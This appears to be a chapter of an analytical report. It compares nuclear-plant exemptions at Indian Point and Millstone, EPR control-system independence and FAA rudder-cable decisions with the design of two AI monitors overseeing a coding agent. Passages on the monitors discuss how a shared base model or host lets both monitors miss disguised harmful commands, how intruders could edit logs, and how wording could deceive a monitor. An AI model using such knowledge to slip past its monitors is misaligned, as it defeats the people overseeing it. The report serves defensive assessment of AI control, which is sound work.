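A fire near the oil reservoir and a fire near the air compressors would require the same manual action, with the same 50 minutes to spare. The NRC accepted the action only for the reservoir area, even though it contains far more fuel, because detectors would report a fire there and foam would suppress it. The two containment zones also shared a single action. The NRC accepted it for the pump area, which had smoke detectors and a system to collect leaking oil, but refused it for the outer ring, which had neither detectors nor suppression.

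Detection mattered so much because Entergy expected operators to act when equipment began to malfunction, rather than when a fire alarm sounded. In a zone without detectors, the NRC thought operators were unlikely to identify fire as the cause, since a pump can lose power for many likelier reasons. Entergy had run simulator exercises, but these began with an announcement that there was a fire or that a fire had caused the reactor to shut down. The exercises therefore showed what operators could do once they knew the cause, but did not test the harder task of identifying it.

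The NRC also put the burden of proof on Entergy. When the NRC asked how far apart the redundant systems were, Entergy gave their distances from things that could start a fire but not from each other. The NRC then assumed there was no meaningful separation.

### Time to spare, and the effect of the same fire

The NRC distinguishes between a feasible action, which operators can complete in time, and a reliable one, which also leaves enough time to cover errors in the estimate. An action that takes 74 of the 75 minutes available can be feasible without being reliable. The spare time matters because crews and fires vary, and Entergy had timed its operators when there was no fire. The NRC's *Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit 3; Exemption* (2012) classifies actions with between 4 and 8.5 minutes to spare as feasible but unreliable. The NRC approved one zone at Unit 3 that relied on two actions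 with 36 and 38 minutes to spare, but rejected another zone that relied on the same two actions, so spare time alone was not enough for approval.

Sometimes the fire that created the need for an action would also delay it. For example, a fire at Unit 2 could cut off the water supply to the pumps that top up the reactor's coolant, and an operator would then have to close one valve and open another by hand. For a fire in the turbine building, Entergy allowed 14 minutes for diagnosis and 18 for the valves, 32 in total. For a fire in the auxiliary building, where the operator had to go, nobody could enter for the first 60 minutes, so the same job would take 78 minutes, three more than were available.

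The NRC did accept a long delay in one Unit 2 room that held all three pumps supplying water to the steam generators after a shutdown. Restarting a pump by hand would take 82 minutes, including an hour's wait for the smoke to clear. In the meantime, operators in the control room could remove the reactor's heat using equipment outside the burning area. The room also had smoke detectors and little to burn, and an exemption from 1984 remained valid.

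The NRC did not use a formula to make these decisions. At Unit 2, it accepted an action with 21 minutes to spare in a coolant pump area that had detectors but no automatic suppression. In a corridor of similar volume with the same protection, it judged a margin of 22.5 minutes too small for a different action. It would have refused the corridor anyway, because that case also depended on the 78-minute job. Still, a developer could not have worked out from these two cases how many minutes are enough.

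Entergy's list omitted some manual actions and included others that were unnecessary. The NRC's *Director's Decision* of October 2012 describes two actions that Entergy had mistakenly left out of its request, an error Entergy blamed on inconsistent naming. In two other zones, inspectors concluded that the manual action was unnecessary because the power supply would switch over automatically, so damage to the cables would not disable the equipment. Three rounds of written questions in 2010 had not revealed either error.

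### The Millstone request

The NRC approved the Millstone request for all four fire areas in October 2017. The areas contained small amounts of combustible material, mostly fire-retardant cable insulation, and generally had smoke detectors. One also had an automatic gas fire-suppression system. The operators would work elsewhere in the plant, on equipment that the owner, Dominion, said the fire would not affect. They would have 45 minutes after the loss of the main water supply to take control of the back-up supply. Once the pumps that top up the reactor's coolant were running again, they would have 72 minutes to open a valve that supplies those pumps with water.

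Compared with most of the refused zones at Indian Point, Millstone had better detection, and its operators did not have to enter the area that had just burned. The history of the request is less reassuring, because for four years the approved analysis left out a shared cause that could disable several valves at once. Dominion had included these actions in a 2011 application but withdrew them in 2012 because they would be needed only if the plant lost the compressed air that works its valves. Dominion did not think a fire scenario had to include that loss. A 2016 inspection found that a loss of outside power would also stop the compressed air, which would not restart by itself and could not be restarted from the control room.

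### Barriers that last 24 minutes

In 2007, the NRC let Indian Point 3 keep fire barriers rated at 24 minutes where section III.G.2 requires one hour. It concluded that the barriers still served the rule's purpose, given the other fire protection in place. In a statement published by the environmental group Riverkeeper (2015), former New York State Assembly member Richard Brodsky says that the NRC found in 2005 that the insulation would last only 27 minutes, and that it then lowered the limit to 24 so that the plant would comply.

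A 24-minute barrier protects a cable as well as a 60-minute one if everything nearby would burn out in 15 minutes. But it gives less protection if that estimate is wrong. If someone leaves a few drums of paint in the area and the fire lasts 40 minutes, only the 60-minute barrier still works. The case for the exemption therefore depends on the plant controlling what people bring into the area for as long as the exemption lasts. A limit set three minutes below a test result also looks as if the regulator fitted the standard to the product, even if the engineering is sound.

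Brodsky sued, and in 2011 a federal district court upheld the NRC's power to grant such exemptions. An appeals court mostly agreed in 2013 but sent the case back because the NRC had not explained why it had not let the public take part. The NRC then invited comments and kept the exemption, and the appeals court upheld the result in 2016. The courts decided whether the NRC had acted lawfully and given adequate reasons, not whether 24 minutes is as safe as 60.

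### The objection that exemptions pile up

New York's Attorney General petitioned the NRC in 2011 to enforce the fire rules at Indian Point. He argued that the NRC should reserve exemptions for extraordinary circumstances, that the rules did not authorise operator actions as fire protection, and that the plant, with more than 17 million people living within 50 miles, still did not comply after 30 years. Riverkeeper later published a list obtained from the NRC of at least 43 exemptions at the plant. Riverkeeper's president complained that fire safety there rested largely on trust that operators would "save the day".

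The NRC replied to the Attorney General that its criteria for exemptions already ensure adequate protection, and that a petition for enforcement was not the right way to challenge them. It imposed no fine for the actions it had refused, because it judged that the violations had very low safety significance and no actual consequences. It also saw no immediate danger, since Entergy had people patrolling the affected zones for fire.

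A count of 43 exemptions is a poor measure of risk, because some may be trivial and others serious. The NRC had also just refused most of what Entergy asked for, which is evidence against the claim that it approved everything. But in its reply the NRC defended exemptions one at a time and did not estimate their combined effect, which is what matters when small losses add up. Exemptions can also depend on the same resource. Entergy relied on a watch crew of seven to carry out the manual actions, whichever zone burned. That is reasonable for one fire at a time, but an earthquake could start several at once.

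### Human review in place of separation between monitors

Suppose the coding agent's developer offers a human reviewer to make up for the separation that monitors A and B would lose. The assessor can ask the same questions about the reviewer that the NRC asked about the operators.

Human review is a plausible substitute for separate hosts, at least against faults that raise an alert, but a weak one for separate base models. When the shared host crashes, the agent stops and someone gets an alert. If A and B misread the same harmful action, they both allow it and no one gets an alert, much as when a fire starts in a zone without detectors. A reviewer who looks only at what the monitors flag will never see that action.

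The reviewer could also read actions that both monitors allowed, but would have to read many of them. If sharing a base model doubles joint misses from 20 to 40 in 10,000 harmful actions, the reviewer has to stop 16 of those 40 to keep the complete design within its limit. If actions are selected at random, a reviewer who never makes a mistake would have to read 40% of everything the monitors allow, and one who recognises half of the harmful actions would have to read 80%. Concentrating on risky commands such as deletions would help, but the reviewer would then miss disguised commands.

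**Does the reviewer have enough time?** Suppose the company can recover deleted data for 60 minutes. The alert takes 5 minutes to arrive, and the reviewer takes another 15 to open it, 20 to understand it and 10 to restore the data. The total is 50 minutes, which is within the limit. But if the reviewer first spends 20 minutes on another alert, the total is 70 minutes and the data can't be recovered. If an action sends customer data to an outsider, there may be no time at all.

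The developer has an advantage over a nuclear plant here, because an agent can usually wait while a person decides what to do, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat. The developer can require approval before the most dangerous actions run, or keep deleted data for a week instead of an hour. Either measure keeps things safe until the reviewer can act, as the control room equipment did for the pump room at Indian Point.

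A fault that affects the monitors may also affect the reviewer, who may depend on the same things. The logs may come from the shared host, where an intruder can edit them. A summary written by the shared base model may describe a harmful deletion as routine cleaning, for the same reason that both monitors allowed it. The developer should give the reviewer the original commands from a separate machine and hide the monitors' verdicts until the reviewer has decided, so that the reviewer doesn't copy their errors. The calculation has to include the time this takes.

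**Did the test resemble real work?** A test has the same weakness as Entergy's simulator exercises if reviewers are told that the next session contains an attack. The developer should mix disarmed harmful actions into ordinary work without warning, at a normal workload and at different hours, and measure how many the reviewers catch and how long they take. The slowest responses matter more than the average, because many responses can come too late even when the average is 30 minutes.

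Human review is easier to justify as a temporary measure. If the developer discovers that two monitors meant to be separate share a host, a person can watch the agent closely until engineers move one of them. Fire patrols were a similar stopgap at Indian Point. Such arrangements tend to last, however. Entergy's plan to replace the refused manual actions with added barriers, rerouted cables and a revised analysis ran until the spring of 2014, more than two years after the refusal. A developer should set a date for stopping the agent if the separation has not been restored by then.

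## Shared software in nuclear protection systems

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling when sensor readings leave the safe range. Designers usually build it from several identical divisions, so that the plant is still protected if one breaks. This works well against worn relays and failed power supplies, which rarely affect two divisions at once. Software doesn't wear out, but if a programmer overlooked a case, the mistake is in every division's copy from the first day. When that case arises, all the copies fail together, because they follow the same instructions on nearly the same readings.

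The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) calls such mistakes latent design defects. Normal testing can miss them because it may take an unusual plant condition to trigger them. The guidance lists three weaknesses that can make redundant divisions fail together: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unidentified dependencies, especially between connected systems. A defect can prevent a needed action or trigger an unneeded one. An unneeded action is usually noticeable because equipment starts or stops, while a failure to act may stay hidden until the plant needs protection. Similarly, an AI monitor's wrongful blocks are usually noticeable, while its misses may stay hidden.

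Two monitors on one base model resemble these divisions more closely than they resemble ships' joined power systems or cables in one room. No breaker or wall can contain a shared flaw, because it is already in both copies. Monitors A and B may fail together less often than identical programs would, since they have different instructions and partly different inputs. But engineers can check a protection program against a written specification, and nobody has a specification of how a language model should judge every possible command. Buying different software does not fully solve the problem, as the shared faults in programs written by different AI agents showed.

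### The EPR's two computer platforms

The EPR is a large reactor made by the French company Areva. In 2009 it was under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland and Flamanville in France, and Areva and the French utility EDF were seeking approval for a British version. Two computer platforms did most of the control and protection. Teleperm XS, made for the nuclear industry, handled protection. SPPA-T2000, a conventional industrial system, ran the plant in normal operation but also performed some protection functions.

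According to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* (2009), the Finnish regulator, STUK, first raised questions about the EPR's control and safety systems in December 2008. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) followed in April 2009 and the French regulator, ASN, in October. In ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), issued on 2 November, all three agreed that the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle". A safety system may have to protect the plant when a control system fails, so the two should not fail together, but in the EPR they had many complex connections. The regulators allowed a different solution in each country, provided that all led to equivalent high levels of safety. Areva responded that nobody had questioned the reactor's actual safety.

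### Britain's objections

HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), a letter to EDF and Areva, details the objections. The companies claimed that Teleperm XS would fail only once in every 100,000 times the plant needed it, and SPPA-T2000 once in every 10,000. Multiplying these figures gives a joint failure rate of one in a billion, but this assumes that the platforms fail independently, and the two were closely connected and had originally come from the same company.

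For comparison, the claimed probability of failure for Sizewell B's software and hardware systems together was one in 10 million. EDF and Areva claimed that two computer systems would be 100 times more reliable than that. Nuclear standards normally limit the claim for a single computer system to one in 10,000, and HSE doubted that anyone could prove a system was more reliable. When the companies recalculated the plant's estimated risk with more credible figures, it came close to HSE's limits or exceeded them, so the safety case depended on the optimistic figures.

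HSE also objected that less important systems could send signals to the protection system, including signals that permitted or vetoed its actions. In usual British practice, signals flow only from the more important system to the less important one. HSE suggested a hardware backup as a possible remedy and noted that Olkiluoto 3, the Finnish EPR, was to have one.

### More evidence or a different design

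*GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes how Britain's main objections led to changes in the design. ONR had by then taken over HSE's nuclear work.

| Objection | Response | Evidence or design? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability claims were too high | Lower claims and a third protection system without computers | Design, then evidence for the lower claims |
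| Less important systems could influence the protection system | Network signals only flow out of the protection system | Design |
| The control room had no displays or manual controls of the highest safety class | Areva and EDF added them | Design |
| Some systems belonged to too low a safety class | Higher classes for those systems | Design |
| Nobody had shown that the systems were diverse and independent | Analysis, then replacement of shared parts | Evidence, which led to design changes |
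| Networks might respond too slowly | Evidence on response times | Evidence |

The change to the reliability claims is worth following in numbers:

| System | Original claim: fails once in | Revised claim: fails once in |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| SPPA-T2000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Non-computerised system | Not in the design | 1,000 |
| All systems, if fully independent | 1 billion | 1 billion |

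The product is the same, but it now depends on three moderate claims instead of two very ambitious ones. The added system also uses a technology that cannot contain the same software defect. However, the product is still valid only if the systems fail independently, and other shared causes of failure remained. A separate study of possible faults led to significant changes in the plant's ventilation and power supplies, and those changes required more control systems.

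Lower claims are also easier to test. ONR expects 50,000 tests of the protection system before the reactor raises power, 48,000 of them statistical. If the system passes all 48,000, engineers can be about 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands, provided the tests represent real demands. Supporting the original claim of one in 100,000 with the same confidence would have taken about 460,000 tests.

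EDF and Areva's own analysis found hardware and software components common to Teleperm XS and SPPA-T2000, even though the two platforms had different names, purposes and histories of use. The companies proposed to replace firmware (built-in software) in one platform and a communications chip in the other, and to ban another chip. AI monitors bought from two suppliers could similarly share a library for reading text.

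EDF and Areva also had to grade how different the systems were. The lowest grade for design staff required the systems to have different designers. A higher grade required separate management teams that did not communicate directly, though both could work for the same company. These grades make a claim of diversity easier to inspect, but they don't measure how often two systems fail together. The NRC likewise warns against relying only on a published method for scoring diversity, because nobody has benchmarked it.

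HSE closed its formal issue in November 2010, before the companies had finished the work. World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* reports that HSE moved the remaining actions to a less serious category. In its 2013 assessment, ONR judged the control systems adequate for construction in Britain, but part of the evidence was still missing. The companies' first paper on independence had mostly described what a demonstration would need, and ONR required a rewrite. The parts of the new backup system also lacked final reliability figures. ONR therefore set further tasks to be completed before milestones such as the delivery of safety equipment or the reactor raising power. Deferring work this way is reasonable for a reactor that nobody can switch on yet, but it would be much riskier for monitors already watching a working agent.

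### What France and Finland accepted

In October 2009, ASN told EDF that it could not confirm the safety of SPPA-T2000 and asked for more justification and a study of a different design. EDF kept both platforms but copied some of SPPA-T2000's protection functions onto Teleperm XS, so that the plant would be better protected if SPPA-T2000 failed during certain accidents. After reviews by its technical support organisation and an advisory committee, ASN (2012) lifted its reservations about Flamanville and concluded that the architecture could guarantee the independence of the safety systems.

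The French modification was smaller than the British one. It helps if SPPA-T2000 fails, but it adds no third technology in case both platforms fail. One reason may be that HSE put great emphasis on calculated probabilities, and the EPR's most serious problems in Britain came from those calculations. Flamanville was also already under construction, which made large changes harder.

In its early review of Olkiluoto 3, STUK expected no notable change to the planned design. But it wanted a clearer account of how systems that backed each other up would stay independent (World Nuclear News, *Stuk requests more details on EPR systems*). STUK approved the overall architecture in April 2014 but still wanted more analysis of what could happen if the system failed (Dalton, 2014, *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System*). The open questions concerned the independence of the digital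 and backup systems (World Nuclear News, *Regulator approves Olkiluoto I&C architecture*). A diverse backup was not enough for STUK, which also wanted to know that the backup did not depend on the system it was meant to replace.

In *Demonstration of independence between C&I systems* (2019), the British regulator ONR later asked the designers of another reactor, the UK HPR1000, for similar evidence.

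### The change in American policy

A 1993 policy required American applicants to analyse each common-cause failure that a digital protection system might suffer. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing either that function or a different function that would protect the plant. This backup could be automatic or manual and did not need to meet the full standards for safety equipment, but it had to be unlikely to be affected by the same failure.

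In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076), Dorman (2022), the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners who head the agency for more flexibility. The paper proposed letting applicants use risk arguments to justify a design, even one with no diverse automatic backup. Dorman's reasons were that digital design processes, guidance on risk-based decisions and checks on risk models had all matured. The older approach would remain available.

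Dorman acknowledged that there was too little experience to calculate the probability of a digital common-cause failure with confidence. Under the proposal, NRC staff would therefore not accept the argument that good design had made such a failure rare in a highly important system. They expected applicants to use a cautious upper bound instead.

The Commission approved the policy in May 2023 with changes. Its marked-up text, the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, says that applicants "must" show that a common-cause failure is reasonably prevented, mitigated or not significant for risk, where Dorman had written "may". Dorman also wanted to keep the requirement for independent displays and manual controls in the main control room, with exceptions only through existing procedures, but the Commission let applicants propose something else if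 the plant has "a commensurate level of safety". This is close to an equivalence clause.

### How reviewers apply the policy

The NRC's 2024 guidance, Branch Technical Position 7-19, Revision 9, puts the policy into practice. Reviewers first consider how important the system is. A cooler for the control room needs less scrutiny than the system that shuts down the reactor, because staff have other ways to control the temperature. But if a minor system is connected to an important one, the applicant has to assess the minor system by the methods that suit the important one.

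For an important system, an applicant can combine several kinds of argument:

| Argument | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Diversity inside the system | Each diverse part can perform the safety function alone, and no shared resource or maintenance tool could defeat them all |
| Testing | The system responds correctly to every possible combination and sequence of inputs |
| Another design measure | The measure deals with the identified causes of failure, and there is a technical basis for expecting it to work |
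| Diverse backup | Another system or an operator can act in time and is unlikely to suffer the same failure |
| Acceptable consequences | Radiation releases and damage stay within set limits even if the software fails |
| Low risk | The failure adds less than one in a million per year to the chance of core damage, and less than one in 10 million to that of a large early release |

Testing alone can work only for very simple devices. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million input combinations at any one moment, before counting sequences of inputs. There are more than 10³⁹ possible commands of 20 typed characters, so no developer could rely on testing alone for a language model.

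The NRC's examples of other design measures include a watchdog timer that puts equipment into a safe state without depending on the system's software. Stopping the agent when a monitor does not answer works the same way, and it also does not protect against a wrong verdict.

To make the low-risk argument, the applicant can assume that the common-cause failure is certain and calculate how much the risk of core damage would rise. Suppose an event that needs the protection software happens once in 1,000 years, and the plant's other equipment and operators fail to prevent core damage in one such event out of 2,000. If the software always fails, the added risk of core damage is one in 2 million per year, which is below the limit. If the other protections fail in one event out of 100, the added risk is one in 100,000 per year, ten times the limit. The applicant may use a failure probability below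 1 if it is conservative and technically justified.

Normal design and checking processes are sufficient when the increase is below the limits and the plant keeps enough defence in depth and safety margin. Above the limits, the applicant must justify other measures or provide a diverse backup. This argument therefore supports accepting a small increase in risk, not a finding of equivalence. The NRC is revising its rules, which may also change this guidance.

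### Whether the newer approach is better

The newer approach lets a plant focus its effort where failure would do the most harm. A backup for a minor function may barely reduce risk, and it creates work and new faults. Two systems that can operate the same valve need rules for which command has priority, and either may operate the valve when it shouldn't. HSE criticised the EPR as overly complex, but the remedy in Britain included a third protection system. That system simplified the safety argument but also gave the plant more equipment to maintain.

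The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, thought the NRC's guidance was still too cautious. In comments published in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, it argued that assuming that failure was certain, on top of cautious assumptions about fires, could distort the results. It wanted to use justified best estimates instead. The NRC replied that the available data and experience did not support any best estimate for digital common-cause failures.

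This lack of data is also the main objection to risk-based arguments in general. The objection is weaker when the applicant assumes that failure is certain, because the calculation then doesn't need the unknown probability. The difficulty is then making sure the rest of the risk model includes everything the software's failure would disable. Some models leave out the components of digital systems or the links between systems. For example, if the same failure blanked an operator's display, a risk estimate that relied on the operator's response would be too low.

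NEI also objected to a draft requirement for independent confirmation that the hazard analysis was "correct and complete", which it considered a higher standard than the NRC applied elsewhere. The final guidance asks the applicant to demonstrate that the analysis is "sufficiently correct and complete". The NRC replied, reasonably, that diversity is needed because nobody can ensure that a design is entirely free of common-cause failures. An applicant who reduces diversity therefore needs stronger grounds for confidence in the design.

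The newer approach seems sound when the applicant assumes the failure will happen and shows that other protections are enough. It is much weaker when the case depends on a probability of failure below 1 that is based mainly on judgement.

### What these regulators might ask about two monitors on one model

The following demands are inferences from how the regulators treated reactors, not positions they have taken on AI:

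| Regulator | Probable demand for monitors A and B |
|---|---|
| ONR (Britain) | Do not multiply the two miss rates, and add a protection that does not use a language model |
| ASN (France) | Find the dangerous actions that only the shared model checks, and have something else check them too |
| STUK (Finland) | Show that the backup needs nothing from the monitors it backs up |
| NRC (United States) | Assume that the shared model fails, and show what would still prevent serious harm |

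The developer's rule engine uses a different technology from the monitors, just as Britain's non-computerised system uses a different technology from the computer platforms. But the British system still provides protection if both computer platforms fail completely, while the rule engine blocks only a fixed list of commands. ONR would probably want the rule engine to cover the main kinds of serious damage, however the agent causes them. A check inside the database would come closer to that coverage, and might be simple enough to have no faults.

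Britain's rule on one-way signals would allow change 3, in which B sees A's verdict, only if A were the more trusted monitor and B could not send anything back that affected A. Even then, B could copy A's mistake. When NEI asked why one-way signals needed analysis, the NRC replied that shared information can itself cause failures.

The American assumption is demanding. If the shared model approved everything, all 10,000 harmful actions a year would reach the remaining protections, which would have to stop 9,975 of them to stay within the agreed total of 25 misses. The developer might justify a milder assumption. A alone misses 1% of harmful actions in tests, so if the year's actions are similar to those tested, the worst result is that A misses 100 and B misses the same 100. The rule engine would have to stop 76 of those, because one of the 25 permitted misses is reserved for the shared host.

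Nuclear protection software fails so rarely that the NRC has to rely on assumptions, but a developer of AI monitors can run two monitors on thousands of harmful actions and count how many both miss. For ordinary misjudgements, that count is better evidence than an assumed failure. Assuming failure is more useful for events that the test cases do not represent, such as a faulty update to the shared model or an attacker's discovery of wording that deceives it.

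## Rudder cables and equivalent safety findings in aviation

American aviation law has an equivalence clause much like the one for German railways. Under 14 CFR 21.21(b)(1), the FAA can approve an aircraft that does not meet an airworthiness provision if compensating factors provide an equivalent level of safety. The manufacturer has to admit that the design falls short of the provision and show what makes up for that shortfall; a good general safety record is not enough.

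The FAA records such a finding in a memorandum, for which the FAA's *Order 8110.112A* (2014) sets standard procedures. A later reader can check the finding only if the memorandum names the provision, the compensating factors and the reasons why they are enough. If the coding agent's developer wrote one for the shared host in change 1, it might contain these entries:

| Entry | Shared host |
|---|---|
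| Provision not met | Monitors A and B must run on separate hosts |
| What the provision protects against | A host fault or a takeover that disables both monitors |
| Compensating factors | The agent stops unless both monitors answer, and another machine sends each monitor a test action every hour |
| Why they are enough | Accidental faults let through at most about 0.3 harmful actions a year |
| What they leave uncovered | An intruder who controls the host |

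The last row would prevent a finding of equivalence until the developer had dealt with takeovers. Without that row, the memorandum would look complete.

Experts can disagree about whether compensating factors are sufficient. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of a December 2019 hearing, includes an example from Michael Collins, a retired FAA engineer. The FAA had let the surface of the 737 MAX's fuel tank become hotter than the regulations allow, on the grounds that Boeing's approach was equally safe. All the FAA engineers working on the issue signed off on this. After an employee reported a safety concern, a panel of experts concluded that the approach was not equivalent. When Collins left the board that oversaw the panel, he had seen no response from the responsible manager. His written statement does not describe the compensating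 factors, so readers cannot judge from it who was right. But the case shows that agreement among the people working on a project is not enough to establish equivalence.

### Debris from one engine

In 1989, an engine on United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart and threw pieces through its casing, which engineers call an uncontained engine failure. The debris damaged all three of the independent hydraulic systems that powered the aircraft's flight controls. The pilots lost the use of every flight control and crashed while trying to land at Sioux City, Iowa. Collins reports 111 deaths, while DeFazio and Larsen (2019) report 112.

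Three hydraulic systems protect against a leak or a broken pump in any one of them. On flight 232, however, the same debris could reach parts of all three, which is the kind of shared cause that common-cause analysis is meant to find.

In 1997, the FAA revised its guidance on engine debris, Advisory Circular 20-128A, after recommendations from an industry committee. According to Collins, the guidance calls for protecting the rudder controls from a fragment as large as a third of an engine disk, a heavy spinning wheel that carries the blades. The underlying rule, 14 CFR 25.903(d)(1), requires design precautions to minimise the hazard if a disk breaks apart.

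The cables that run from the 737's cockpit to its rudder follow a 1960s design. Collins describes a single chain of control, in which one cut cable during take-off could lead to a catastrophic loss of control. Gates, in *New safety issues raised on Boeing 737 Max and 787 Dreamliner*, describes duplicate sets of cables without enough separation. The accounts differ on redundancy, but in both, debris from one engine could leave the pilots unable to control the aircraft.

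### The dispute over the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The rudder cables played no part in either crash, but the dispute about the cables became public because DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the House transport committee and its aviation subcommittee, came across it while investigating the crashes. They described it in a letter to the head of the FAA in November 2019.

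The dispute began in March 2014, when a manager in the Transport Airplane Directorate, the FAA's office for large aircraft, wrote in a memo that Boeing had not protected the MAX's rudder cable adequately. Boeing had earlier agreed to follow the latest guidance. It objected that changes would be impractical and mentioned the possible effect on "resources and program schedules". The directorate found this unacceptable and said it would issue a paper requiring Boeing to protect the cable.

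The FAA's eventual issue paper did the opposite, letting Boeing show compliance without changing the design. In an issue paper, the FAA and a manufacturer agree on how the manufacturer will show that it complies with a rule. The FAA drafted this one in July 2015 and completed it in 2016. DeFazio and Larsen report that at least six FAA specialists refused to concur. Collins says all seven engineers assigned to the question refused, as did the project's pilot.

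An FAA employee then took the matter to the agency's internal safety review process, which appointed a panel of four engineers and two managers from several FAA offices. In January 2017, the panel recommended telling Boeing that there was not enough information to determine whether the design complied. It also rejected Boeing's claim that changes were impractical, because it had identified two practical ones. Collins, who sat on the four-member board that oversaw the panel, describes its conclusion more strongly. He says the panel found that the method in the issue paper did not comply with the regulations.

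The board agreed with the panel and sent its recommendations to the responsible manager. According to Collins, this manager had already overruled the specialists on the issue paper. The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). In June, the directorate upheld the issue paper.

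### Practicality instead of equivalence

Collins calls the rudder case a disagreement over the "method of compliance", which is different from a finding of equivalence. For an equivalence finding, Boeing would have had to accept that the cables did not meet the rule and name something that compensated for the shortfall. Instead, the FAA let Boeing show that the existing design met the rule, so nobody had to name a compensating factor. Boeing's main objection, that a redesign would be impractical, could at most have supported a different kind of permission.

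A developer could avoid the harder question in the same way. Suppose a policy requires "adequate separation" between monitors, and the developer argues that two virtual machines on one host are adequate because a second host would delay the launch. The delay is not evidence that the developer has met the policy or has compensated for not meeting it, so the assessor should ask which of these the developer is claiming.

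Practicality also depends on when someone raises the question. Certification was three years away when the directorate's manager wrote the first memo, but less than two months away when the panel reported. Collins says that FAA managers dropped the demand for a redesign as certification approached and Boeing had still not changed the design. If a regulator accepts lack of time as a reason, a manufacturer can strengthen its case by waiting.

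The Airbus A320neo shows that a regulator can approve an aircraft and have its design changed later. According to Collins, the A320neo had a similar rudder design when it was approved, but the European regulator and Airbus agreed that Airbus would later bring a design that followed the 1997 guidance into production. This kind of agreement lets an aircraft enter service on time without making the weakness permanent.

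A time limit works only if someone enforces it. In December 2013, the FAA gave Boeing 48 months to make the fuel gauge system on new aircraft of an earlier 737 series comply with a rule against fuel tank ignition. Near the end of that period, Boeing asked for more time. Collins drafted a refusal, but his manager held it for several months until Boeing withdrew the request. Boeing then applied again, and the FAA granted a permanent exemption on condition that Boeing made some improvements. This is Collins's account of a decision he opposed, but the same thing could happen when two monitors are allowed to share a host "until the next release".

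### The explanations from the FAA and Boeing

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after these decisions, defended how the agency makes them. He told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the agency's procedures are designed to encourage debate and that the managers involved are experts themselves. He said that someone has to decide for the agency, and that a manager may have a broader view than a specialist. He denied that the manufacturer's wishes determine the outcome. The directorate had earlier told the oversight board that it had met the board's intent by following the FAA's existing rules and procedures. According to Gates, Boeing said that it had properly considered and addressed the issue and that the FAA had thoroughly reviewed and approved the result.

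Dickson's general point is sound. If every specialist had a veto, one mistaken objection could block a safe design. A manager might also reasonably worry that a late change to the flight controls would introduce new errors, or judge that engine debris would very rarely cut a cable just when the pilots needed the rudder.

But these replies address only whether the directorate followed its procedures, and none explains why the panel was wrong about the cables. The panel had identified two design changes it considered practical. To rebut the panel, a manager would have to show that those changes were impractical or unnecessary.

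The Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process, a panel appointed by the US transport secretary, was less critical of the FAA than the House committee was. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) called the certification system effective. The FAA had approved the MAX by amending the certificate it first issued for the 737 in 1967, so it could concentrate on the changes and what they affected. Experts told the panel that starting again with a new certificate would not have made the aircraft safer. But the panel wanted the FAA to pay more attention to how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft, and to the effect of many changes over time.

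The rudder cables stayed the same, but the engines whose debris might hit them were new. Similarly, a developer may leave monitor B unchanged and still weaken its protection by giving the agent a newer model that disguises harmful commands better.

### How much the specialists' dissent proves

Across the specialists, the panel and the oversight board, Collins counts at least 13 engineers, four managers and a pilot who disagreed with the approved method. In his 29 years at the FAA, he had never seen so many people document a disagreement.

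The number of specialists on one side can mislead on its own, because people who work together and read the same documents may make the same mistake, as AI judges do. The panel's view carries more weight than a few extra signatures from the project team, because its members came from several offices and many had not been involved in the original discussions. In the fuel tank case, all the engineers had signed, but a panel from outside the project disagreed with them, so an outside review is useful whether the specialists object or agree.

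In at least one other case, later events supported a specialist whom managers had overruled. During certification of the Boeing 787, an FAA specialist proposed enclosing its lithium-ion battery in a steel box vented to the outside. FAA managers rejected the proposal and left most of the certification work to Boeing. After two dangerous battery incidents, the FAA grounded the fleet and then required changes that included such a box.

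Collins and the committee chairs chose these examples to support their criticism, and there is no count of how often managers overruled specialists and were right. The battery case is evidence that such dissent can identify a real danger, but not that the dissenters were right about the rudder cables.

The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a survey of FAA safety staff. Of the respondents who worked in aircraft certification, 56% thought that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. However, 71% of all respondents believed that their immediate manager supported safety. Only a quarter of the staff responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

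DeFazio and Larsen's letter also says that Boeing reportedly built about 40 787s with a design change before the FAA approved it. The change removed copper foil that helped protect part of the wing from lightning. The FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019, but FAA management accepted it a week later. The FAA later asked Boeing to calculate the risk of a fuel tank explosion caused by lightning, so the agency could decide whether those aircraft needed corrective action.

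An assessor who sees the calculation only after the product is in use is under pressure to accept it, because refusing would mean expensive repairs. The coding agent's developer should therefore ask for approval before moving both monitors to one host.

### A good record with a different engine

The issue paper on the rudder cables also cited the "excellent" service record of the CFM56 engine on the previous 737 as a reason to expect a similarly low rate of uncontained failures from the MAX's new LEAP engine. Gates attributes this argument to Boeing. DeFazio and Larsen attribute it to the FAA and call it "nonsensical", but they acknowledge that it was not part of the formal showing of compliance.

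"Nonsensical" is too harsh, because the same manufacturer, CFM International, makes both engines, and its success with the older one is some reason to expect the new one to be reliable. But that record is weak evidence for the new engine, which is larger. The 2017 panel considered the two so different that the older engine's performance was not relevant to predicting the new one's.

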